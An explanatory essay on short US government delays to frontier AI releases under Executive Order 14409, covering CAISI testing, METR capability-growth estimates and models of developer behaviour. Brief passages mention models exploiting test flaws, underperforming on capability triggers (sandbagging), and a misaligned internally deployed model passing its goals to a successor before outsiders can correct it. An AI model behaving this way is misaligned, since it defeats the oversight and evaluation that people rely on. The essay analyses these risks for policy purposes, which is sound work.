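# Short government delays to frontier AI releases: the timing argument, the costs and the procedure

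## What pre-release review is and how the United States came to it

In pre-release review, a government body tests an artificial intelligence (AI) model before the developer releases it to the public. The practice began in the United States in 2024, with voluntary agreements between a federal testing institute and two companies. It became more formal on 2 June 2026, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It raises the question of whether a government may hold back a finished model for days or weeks to test it.

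The models at issue are frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A handful of companies build them in the United States, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. The models are general-purpose, and one that is good at writing and repairing software also tends to be good at finding flaws that an attacker could use to break in.

A developer usually deploys a new model in stages. The first is internal deployment, when the developer uses the model inside the company, including for its own AI research. It may then open the model to a small group of chosen customers, called trusted partners, in a limited release, before releasing it to the public. A review can take place before the limited release or before the public release, and much of the confusion about the American scheme comes from not distinguishing the two.

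### What happens in a review

The developer first gives the testers access to the model. In the United States the testers work mainly at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, the measures that stop a released model from helping with dangerous requests. They do this because a tester whose request is refused learns very little about what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

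Officials then test for particular dangers, mainly cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Experts from other agencies can join through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

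What happens after the review depends on the findings. The developer may release the model unchanged, strengthen its safeguards first, or limit the release. The government may also block the release altogether, though CAISI's agreements seem poorly suited to that, because NIST describes their purpose as sharing information and encouraging voluntary improvements. A block would have to come from another part of the government. Shortly before the planned signing of an earlier draft of the executive order, Mitchell (2026), in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, reported, citing people familiar with the text, that the draft would put off deciding what to do about a model that failed its vetting. The signed order has no provision for this either.

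A company can choose to delay a release, or the government can request or order a delay. Anthropic voluntarily limited the release of its Mythos model out of concern that hackers could turn it against critical infrastructure, Fortune (2026) reported. Executive Order 14409 roughly provides for the government to request a delay, with officials getting time with a model if the developer agrees. In June 2026 the administration ordered Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this order among the approaches the administration has taken besides the voluntary one.

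The origin of pre-release review matters when estimating its burden, because a company that would have waited a month anyway loses nothing when the government asks it to wait a month. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, objected on this basis that pre-release approvals were "solving a problem that didn't really exist", since Anthropic and others were already keeping such models from the public (quoted in Pigman, 2026, *Who killed Trump's AI order?*). That was a fair description of Mythos, but it will hold in the future only if every company that builds a comparable model also withholds it from the public, including a company with less money and more to gain from being first.

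### From the first agreements to the Mythos alarm

The testing institute predates the Trump administration's interest in it. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 led to the creation of the US AI Safety Institute, which announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Each agreement gave the institute access to major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working with its British counterpart. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

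Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but the institute survived. In June 2025 the administration renamed it CAISI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation in the name of national security, but Tom's Hardware judged that the institute's core work had stayed much the same.

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. A preview version identified thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. Anthropic did not release the model to the public but gave selected organisations early access through Project Glasswing. According to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht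 and Phillips-Robins, 2026), major companies with early access warned that the model could undermine the security of critical US infrastructure, which led officials who had shown little interest in AI rules to begin discussing them. Kevin Hassett, who directed the National Economic Council, went further and called for oversight like the Food and Drug Administration's, under which a developer would have to prove a model safe before releasing it.

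On 4 May 2026, according to press reports, the administration was considering compulsory measures. The first concrete result was milder. On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI covering evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. Anthropic and OpenAI had meanwhile renegotiated their 2024 agreements, and a spokesperson told Axios that those partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). Five of the leading American developers were now taking part in voluntary testing.

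CAISI was a weak foundation for all this, with no permanent basis in statute. It had just lost a director, Collin Burns, after four days, and his successor, Chris Fall, left after a few months. An Associated Press report from November 2026, published in Independent en Español as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, puts the centre's budget at 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. By then the centre had been renamed CAISSI and had no permanent head.

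### The order Trump declined to sign, and the one he signed

The administration planned to go further with an executive order, and invited the leaders of the main AI companies to the Oval Office for a signing on 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

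It is less certain who changed Trump's mind. Several outlets reported a call from Sacks, who feared that a voluntary review could one day become mandatory. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had also helped to persuade the White House. Musk denied it, and Meta said that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the decision. An anonymous source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) gave the simpler explanation that Trump "just hates regulation". Within the industry, Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the voluntary vetting. More than 60 conservative figures, including Steve Bannon, had urged Trump to go further and make testing mandatory.

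Less than two weeks later, on 2 June, Trump signed a nearly identical text in private. The official version has very few changes from the leaked draft in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The lobbying firm BGR singled out two of them in its *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final text cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30 and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the drafting agencies must consult. Some in the industry had pushed for 14 days. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR, concluded that Sacks had won the dispute over timing but lost overall, since practically the same document became policy.

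### Section 3, clause by clause

Most of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the government's own computer systems. Section 3, which fills little more than a page of the Federal Register, covers model review. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a test and a voluntary framework around it.

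**The classified benchmark.** Under clause (a), the agencies develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and set a threshold. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The order does not define the term, so a developer cannot tell from the published text whether its model qualifies. It can only ask, or rely on whatever assessments the agencies share "as appropriate".

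The clause is also narrower than the debate around it, because it covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the definition, and any government testing of it would have to happen under CAISI's separate agreements.

Clause (b) lists what developers could do under the framework. The first item is to consult the government on whether a model still under development counts as covered, so as written, the developer starts the process.

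The developer may then give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before the date it plans to open the model to "other trusted partners". Confidentiality, security and intellectual-property protections apply.

The 30 days come before a model's release to partners, not its release to the public. Press accounts have often skipped the partner stage. Pigman, for instance, described the draft's 90 days as access before public release. If a developer plans to open a model to a group of banks and software firms on 1 September, government access could begin as early as 2 August. The public might get the model in mid-September or in December, because the order sets no length for the partner stage and no date for public release.

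The public's wait may be a good deal longer than 30 days, but the review need not delay anybody if the developer hands the model over while its own staff are still testing it. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a one-week review would satisfy the text. A week or a month may not be long enough to find the danger, and the Congressional Research Service lists too short a review among the scheme's possible gaps, along with criteria that are too narrow and developers that decline to take part.

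The last item in clause (b) has developers work with the government to select the trusted partners. The stated aim is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. There is a sound argument for this, since officials may know better than a software company which utilities and hospitals most need time to repair their systems. But early access to the best model is also worth money. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who support the scheme on balance, concede that it gives officials a way to pick winners and losers, and that organisations left out may be less prepared for new attacks. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that it could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. His worry had a recent basis, since the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year.

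Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 may be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The May draft had the same wording. The disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves any authority agencies already have under other laws. Section 5 also states that the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer could not sue on the basis of clause (c) alone. People have disputed how voluntary the arrangement is in practice since the day the order was signed, and more so since the June delays to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

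The framework that would fill in the details met its August deadline, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose its contents. The White House had still not published them on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. At the end of September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a separate accord on the companies' internal controls. In it, the companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to have an independent oversight committee meet by 31 January 2027, as iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported in December.

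### Where people disagree

One dispute is whether acting early is worth more than acting late. Frazier and Rozenshtein think it is. They argue that a government without an orderly process will improvise one under pressure after the first serious attack, and will overreach. Another argument for acting early is that capabilities grow quickly. Sacks and those who agree with him reply that the companies were already careful and that an early rule becomes permanent.

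People also disagree about how much harm a short delay does. A developer that takes part may release its model later than one that does not, and Sacks warned that review would slow American companies in their race with China. Delays can also accumulate. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed to a recent three-month period in which developers released six models, a heavy load for a small testing centre with a 90-day window. But a delay can also give defenders time to prepare. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that, for Mythos, a few weeks' lead might have been all that defenders needed, though they expect biological threats to require far longer preparation. They add that a check on release can miss some of the most serious future risks, which may arise from internal deployment.

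The remaining question is who decides, and by what rules. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has used the phrase "opaque and essentially lawless" for a system in which the government gets access to models through back channels, on terms that change from case to case. Frazier and Rozenshtein used the phrase in May to argue for signing the order. A critic could now call the order itself opaque, because the benchmark is classified and the framework is unpublished.

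## The argument that early action beats late action under exponential growth

The usual case for acting early on AI starts from the premise that the technology moves faster than government. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, observes that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act. Amodei published the essay after Trump had signed the June order. He welcomed the order but worried that governments' early steps were "at least a year out of step" with the technology.

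Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. The capability of the best models doubles at a steady rate.
2. Governments respond with a lag, because they need time to notice a problem, agree on a rule and hire people who can apply it.
3. The harm that models can do rises with their capability.

It follows that each month of waiting multiplies the problem by a constant factor, so a government should act sooner rather than later. The formula for steady doubling is

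C(t) = C0 × 2^(t/d)

where C0 is capability today, t is the time that has passed and d is the doubling time. If d is four months, a year contains three doublings, and a government that waits a year faces 2^3 = 8 times the capability it faces now. A single month multiplies capability by about 1.19. On these figures, Amodei's year out of step amounts to an eightfold shortfall.

The arithmetic is sound if the premises are. It is much less clear that it supports holding back a finished model for 30 days.

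### How fast capability doubles

The best-known estimates of d come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete a set of tasks, and times them. It then runs a model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in far less time, because the two hours are how long a skilled person takes.

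Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. They also found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the exercise in January with a larger set of tasks. The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the start date of the fit.

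| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Implied growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times |

The often-quoted 89-day figure is the least secure of these. METR published no confidence interval for it, but did publish one of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023. METR's estimate since 2024 was also 109 days before it changed its tasks and testing software. Later estimates are closer to four months. Dror Poleg, who charts METR's results for 26 models, gives a fitted doubling time of about 129 days since 2023. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies a similar method to a separate benchmark, gives 4.8 months. Four months, or 122 days, seems a fair working value.

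The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, including failed attempts and tasks that no human finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In March, METR (2026) had described errors of a factor of two in either direction as common, and found that other reasonable curves would cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. This is reassuring for the timing argument, because an error that shifts every horizon by the same proportion leaves d unchanged.

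More troubling, the test can no longer reliably measure the best models. When METR added an early version of Mythos to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The steady doubling that the argument assumes is therefore hardest to confirm for the models that governments now want to review.

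METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and in the rest of the title they describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

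Doublings of the time horizon also may not all represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In METR's January table, GPT-4 has a horizon of about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of 60 minutes, so part of the recorded growth between them was probably easy to achieve. By the same reasoning, if horizons keep doubling beyond 30 minutes, progress is faster than the straight line on METR's chart suggests.

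### What a 30-day delay does to the curve

Suppose that reviews put back every public release by L days, while developers go on building at the same pace. Public capability on any date is then what it would otherwise have been L days earlier:

C_public(t) = C0 × 2^((t − L)/d) = C(t) × 2^(−L/d)

With a delay of 30 days and a doubling time of 122 days, the last factor is 2^(−30/122) = 0.84, so the delay holds public capability about 16% below its undelayed level. The shortfall would be 21% at METR's shortest doubling time and 10% at its longest. For a one-week delay, it is about 4% at the 122-day doubling time.

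The last factor does not contain t, so the shortfall does not build up. A 30-day delay moves releases planned for 1 January, 1 April and 1 July to 31 January, 1 May and 31 July. After ten such releases, the public is still 30 days behind, and its models still double in capability every four months. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, likewise expected slower releases to leave everyone "a fixed amount behind", with no cumulative damage to American AI (*White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, June 2026).

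He also quoted a commentator, Andrew Curran, who predicted that the gap between public models and the developers' internal ones would steadily widen. If delays stay the same length, the gap stays constant in days but widens in hours of human work, because the horizon grows exponentially. When the undelayed horizon is 16 hours, a 30-day delay leaves the public with 13.5 hours, a difference of 2.5. When the undelayed horizon reaches 128 hours, the same delay leaves the public with 108, a difference of 20.

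The 16% is an average over a smooth curve, but models arrive in steps, so nobody uses a model that is 16% worse. If a developer releases a model every 60 days and each release is delayed by 30 days, the public has the previous model for half the time and is about 29% behind during that half. For the other half, it has the same model it would have had without the delay.

The eightfold figure and the 16% figure therefore measure different things. If a government does nothing for a year, it will face eight times the capability when it acts. Delaying each release by 30 days prevents none of that growth. The delay lets the government see each model a month before the public does, which may be very useful, but that lead doesn't grow with later releases.

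### The comparison with Covid

The spread of Covid-19 in early 2020 is a standard example of exponential growth that officials took seriously too late. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recall that epidemiologists dismissed the disease as less prevalent than flu. They also cite the International Energy Agency, which for over a decade predicted that solar power would level off or shrink while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year. They argue that people find exponential growth hard to believe even when they have the data.

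Early action against an epidemic is so effective because preventing an infection also prevents the infections it would have caused. In an invented outbreak, new infections double every five days until a lockdown turns growth into decline. If the lockdown comes when 16,000 people a day are catching the disease, the decline starts from that number. If it comes ten days earlier, the decline starts from 4,000 a day, and the whole epidemic, before the lockdown and after it, is about a quarter of the size.

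A release delay does not slow the growth of AI capabilities. If officials hold back a January model for 30 days, the developer still trains the April model on the same schedule, and it is just as capable when it arrives. The equivalent in an epidemic would be a measure that postponed every infection by 30 days but prevented none. Hospitals would have an extra month to prepare.

The epidemic argument carries over to AI only if the government delays something that feeds later growth. There is now some evidence that AI models do feed later growth, though mostly inside the companies that develop them. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR worked at Anthropic with access to internal data, staff and results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast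 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought the true multiple could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3. It attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, again with wide uncertainty.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rival explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

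If METR is right, AI models resemble infections to some extent, since today's models help to produce tomorrow's. The doubling time would then be getting shorter instead of holding steady, which would make waiting to act worse. But the models that do this work are deployed internally. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one step at Mythos. Developers could keep using their models internally to build new ones during a delay to public release. The delay would slow growth only if it also restricted that internal use, or if developers needed the revenue or data from a release to build the next model.

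This objection doesn't apply to Mowshowitz's comparison with Covid, because that comparison concerns governments. In his telling, some people warned in January 2020 that the virus would spread and that the country should prepare. By February they were obviously right, and the government did nothing. In March it locked the country down under rules it made up as it went along, and the people who had warned got the blame. He adds that officials later slowed the vaccine rollout by making sure that preferred groups got their doses first. He saw the same pattern in the White House's handling of GPT-5.6, where officials with no rules in place were deciding customer by customer who could use a model.

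The parable is a good argument for having written rules in 2024 or 2025, but it is not an argument for reviewing any one model for longer.

### Early relative to what

People who disagree about early action often mean different things by "early". A rule can be early because it comes before any model is dangerous, as with California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. Dean Ball opposed the bill at the time in Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, where he noted that most of its supporters basically agreed that the models of the day did not pose the threats they had in mind. A review can be early because it comes before a particular model reaches customers, as under Executive Order 14409, or before the developer uses the model internally.

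An intervention can be early by one of these standards and late by another. When the administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, the public did not yet have the model. But the reported reason for the request was that GPT-5.6 had capabilities like those of Mythos, so the worrying capability already existed. OpenAI's staff had presumably been using the model for some time.

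Exponential growth is a strong reason to start building institutions before models become dangerous, because institutions take years to build. It is also a reason to look at internal deployment, if models speed up the development of their successors. Under the formula, a delay just before release produces only a constant lag. It also gives testers and defenders a month, in which they may or may not get useful work done.

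### Building the capacity before anyone needs it

The strongest argument for early review is that the first reviews give the government practice. Winter and Bullock point out that it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design powers that are both lawful and flexible. They think a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably start too late to respond proportionately.

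The doubling formula makes this more precise. Let C* be the capability at which models become dangerous enough to need firm control. Growth reaches that level after

t* = d × log2(C*/C0)

and an institution that takes time T to build must be under construction by t* − T. Nobody knows C*, but the logarithm means that even a large error in guessing it buys little time. Suppose officials think that the dangerous level is eight times today's. At a four-month doubling time, they have 12 months. If they are far too pessimistic, and the true level is ten times higher than they thought, they gain only another 13. An agency that takes two years to build would miss the nearer date by a year and meet the later one with a month to spare.

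Testing is a skill that takes time to learn, even for specialists. METR's standard evaluation involves about a thousand runs, which should take a day. In practice it takes at least one or two weeks, because the test systems break, tasks need repair, and reviewers have to check whether the model earned its score or exploited a flaw in the test. A government team trying this for the first time in an emergency would probably need longer. On this view, the more than 40 evaluations CAISI had completed by May 2026 were worth doing even where they found nothing alarming, and the case for having started in 2024 looks strong.

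But a government can get most of this practice without delaying any releases, by testing models that are already public, or new ones while the developer is still testing them. Winter and Bullock themselves want to build capacity while avoiding early restrictions. They would have governments spend almost without limit on preparation, even if a given measure had a 95% chance of wasting the money, but they treat any harm to innovation as serious. Their example of a light burden is the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule, which they estimate would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. A 30-day hold on a release is a much heavier burden.

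A hold gives officials practice in deciding whether to delay a release. They find out who has the authority to ask for a delay, what evidence is enough, and how fast a developer can respond. They can't learn this by testing models that are already public, because no release depends on the result. But if a review delays a popular model by several weeks and finds nothing, companies and the public may resist the next review, even if it is necessary.

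### The case for waiting

The premise that harm rises with capability depends on several unstated steps. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score the results. Most jobs are messier, and METR found that models do worse on messier tasks. Naam compares the benchmark with data on how AI companies use their own models. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, models can handle research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from the benchmark give lengths 33 and 41 times greater, respectively.

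A 33-fold gap may not be reassuring, because it is only about five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate. Naam replies that performance on real work is growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend, so the gap is widening. But growth on real work is not slow by ordinary standards. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates that the company's agents raised their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours from 23% in March to 46% in October.

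Even a model that does real work well may cause little harm. Ball observed in 2024 that the damage from a cyberattack depends on the size and value of the target, and need not match the attacker's skill. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon also needs equipment and has to carry out many physical steps. Harm could therefore lag behind capability for years. It could also arrive abruptly. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht describes how systems might remain just short of some transformative ability for many months until a fairly minor improvement gives them that ability.

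The effect of a short delay depends on how harm grows with capability. If harm grew with the square of capability, a 30-day delay would keep it 29% below the level it would have reached without the delay, compared with 16% if harm grew in proportion to capability. If harm begins only when capability reaches a threshold, the delay postpones its start by 30 days.

Poor information is a further reason to wait. Amodei concedes that in 2023 and 2024 there was a high risk that legislation would impose pointless requirements while missing the most important dangers. He refers to the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information they need to weigh complicated trade-offs, and to the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws in 2025,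 so that evidence could accumulate, and turned to binding rules only after Mythos. Hayek's point favours waiting, but the Collingridge dilemma also implies that waiting too long makes a technology's effects harder to manage.

Recent legislation illustrates the problem. Leicht, writing in mid-2025, describes how the European Union's AI Act repeatedly fell behind the technology. Its drafters first regulated deployed systems, but developers then turned to general-purpose models. After the drafters added thresholds for the computing power used in training, developers began to get better results by using more computing power when a model answers. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model of a leading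 system.

Winter and Bullock think that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect, so legislators usually can't limit the damage from a bad early rule by quickly correcting it. Leicht worries that a mistake would "calcify misguided barriers". This concern applies less to a delay of days set by executive order than to one set by statute, because a president can change an order with a signature, but that also makes the delay easier to lengthen.

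A government could try to escape the dilemma by passing a rule now that takes effect only when models reach a stated capability. Winter and Bullock list such if-then commitments among the promising options. Leicht doubts that they would work, because companies wouldn't know when a vague trigger applied, and they could get around a precise one by training models towards the test or having them underperform on it. Lawmakers also get little credit for a law with no immediate effect. METR has had difficulty measuring the best models since May, which strengthens his objection because a trigger based on time horizons would already be close to unusable.

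Ball argued that waiting keeps options open at little risk. In his view, anyone who thought waiting would be fatal had to believe all of the following: that models would leap from harmless to catastrophic, that nobody would control them, and that policymakers would stay indifferent for the 6 to 18 months in which this happened. He found the leap the most plausible of these and the indifference the least plausible, given how radically governments had taken control of daily life within weeks during the pandemic.

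The events of 2026 mostly support Ball. Mythos was something of a leap, but Anthropic kept it from the public, and the administration went from little interest to an executive order in about two months. The government could still act after waiting until 2026, but it did so without a settled process, as Winter and Bullock had warned, and Ball himself came to criticise the result as opaque. Pandemic policy also supports both sides, since governments can move within weeks but may act poorly when they do.

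Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of postponing a decision until more is known. This benefit is large when information arrives quickly and when the decision is hard to reverse. Exponential growth makes waiting riskier, but it also means officials learn more while they wait. If capability doubles every four months, a legislature that waits a year faces models eight times as capable, but it has also seen three doublings' worth of models in use before writing its rule.

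The same reasoning applies to releasing a model, and it favours a short delay. Holding a model back for 30 days also postpones a decision until more is known, and officials can end the delay whenever they like. Releasing the model is harder to reverse. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic had to in June, but users will still know about any software flaws they have already found with it. The developer cannot switch off an open-weight model, because anyone can copy and run its published parameters. Waiting therefore has the greatest option value for open-weight models, provided that the review has a real chance of finding something that would change the decision.

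## What theory predicts developers will do when releases are delayed

A developer that expects a government to delay its release can finish its model sooner, or use it more internally while the public waits. The arithmetic in the last section left out such responses because it assumed that developers carry on as before. Two theoretical accounts predict that responses like these could make a delay do more harm than good.

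### Two firms racing to release

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preprint without peer review, models release timing as a race. Two firms start developing a model at the same moment, and the only thing each decides is when to release. Waiting makes the model better, though by less and less, and Qi assumes that a better model also does less harm. The firm that releases first takes more than half of the market, because customers build on its product and find it costly to switch. A firm that releases at time t earns

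payoff = e^(−rt) × v(q(t)) × s

where q(t) is the model's quality after t of development, v is what that quality is worth to customers, s is the firm's market share, and r is the rate at which the firm discounts later income.

Suppose two firms plan to release on 1 June, and whichever releases first gets 70% of the market. Either firm could release a practically identical model on 31 May and get 70% of the market instead of half. Its rival then has a reason to choose 30 May, and so on. This stops at the date when releasing first is worth no more than releasing a well-finished model second, for the remaining 30%. Both firms would have earned more if both had waited, but neither can rely on the other to wait.

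In Qi's numerical example, welfare is the value to customers minus the harm to society, and the unit of time is arbitrary. The quality figures below follow from Qi's formula and are percentages of the best possible model's quality.

| Rule | Release time | Quality at release | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.38 | 32% | −0.59 |
| Tax equal to the expected harm | 0.78 | 54% | 0.11 |
| Binding promises to wait | 2.40 | 91% | 0.70 |
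| Minimum standard | 2.64 | 93% | 0.71 |
| Waiting period of 0.19 | 0.38 | 17% | −1.14 |

A minimum standard works because it rules out early release. Both firms keep developing until they meet it. A regulator who sets the standard at the right level gets the best possible outcome, but setting it too high wastes time.

According to Qi, a waiting period makes matters worse. A firm must announce that its model is finished and then wait while the regulator reviews it. Development stops at the announcement because the regulator needs a fixed model to examine. Firms still race to reach the market first, so they announce earlier by the length of the wait. The public gets the model on the same day as it would have without the wait, but the firm has spent less time developing it.

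Executive Order 14409 looks more like a waiting period than a standard, because it caps the length of government access but sets no threshold that a model must meet. Qi also warns that a standard may work as a delay if officials cannot define it precisely, and cites the European Union's repeatedly late technical standards as an example.

### Whether development stops during a review

Qi acknowledges that the result depends on the freeze. Qi expects that firms would release their models later and in better condition if they could keep improving them during the wait. The preprint compares the freeze to drug regulation, where a company can't reformulate a drug while officials review it.

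In American AI reviews the freeze seems to be only partial. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in August officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, so the underlying model probably changes little during the review. But developers can usually strengthen the safeguards without making CAISI's results out of date, because many safeguards are filters and monitoring systems that run alongside the model, and CAISI often tests versions without them. Testers who are trying to break the safeguards would have to test again after each change. In Qi's model, the reason to keep developing is that it reduces harm, and much of the work that does so can continue during a real review.

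The proof also has a more basic problem. Under a waiting period of length D, both firms' income arrives D later, so both payoffs shrink by the same factor, e^(−rD), and the date at which they are equal doesn't move. Qi's appendix shows this but then concludes, without a further step, that firms announce D earlier. It follows instead that they announce on the date when they would otherwise have released, and release the same model D later. In the numerical example, welfare would then be −0.58, slightly better than with no rule, because releases there do more harm than good and the wait postpones them. So even with a complete freeze, the model does not show that an equal wait for everyone leads to worse products.

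A firm would have reason to rush if its rival did not have to wait, because a 30-day review would force it to submit its model 30 days sooner to reach the market on the same day. Such uneven delays could easily arise under the American scheme, which is voluntary and, according to Axios, excludes open models. Qi's warning is more convincing when applied to uneven delays than to delays in general.

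Two other assumptions in Qi's model matter for the cases of 2026. The first is that harm falls as quality rises. This is plausible for an AI model with bugs or weak safeguards, but officials became interested in Mythos because it was so good at finding software flaws. The second is that time is valuable only for development. Qi's model doesn't include anyone repairing software during the wait, so its results could not show a benefit to defenders, however large.

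The evidence that companies race is fairly good, though not uniform. Qi points out that xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released frontier models between 12 and 24 November 2025, and that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when safety measures lagged behind capabilities. But in April, after Qi posted the preprint on 31 March, Anthropic kept Mythos from the public although no rule required it.

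### The company keeps its model while the public waits

Qi's firms earn nothing from a model until they release it. Real developers start using a model as soon as it works, and the other account of how delay can backfire starts from this fact. AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published *Beware delaying public deployment* in July 2026. The essay tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless the developer also slows down development and internal deployment. Its argument has four steps:

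1. A company finishes a model, and its staff begin using it, including for AI research. A delay to public release does not stop them.
2. The public stays on an older model for longer. This widens the internal-public gap, the difference in capability between the best model a developer uses internally and the best one the public can use.
3. The internal model helps to build a more capable successor. If it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, it may pass those goals on.
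4. Outsiders find out what the model can do only when they get access to it. By then the successor may already exist, and it may be too late to correct the problem.

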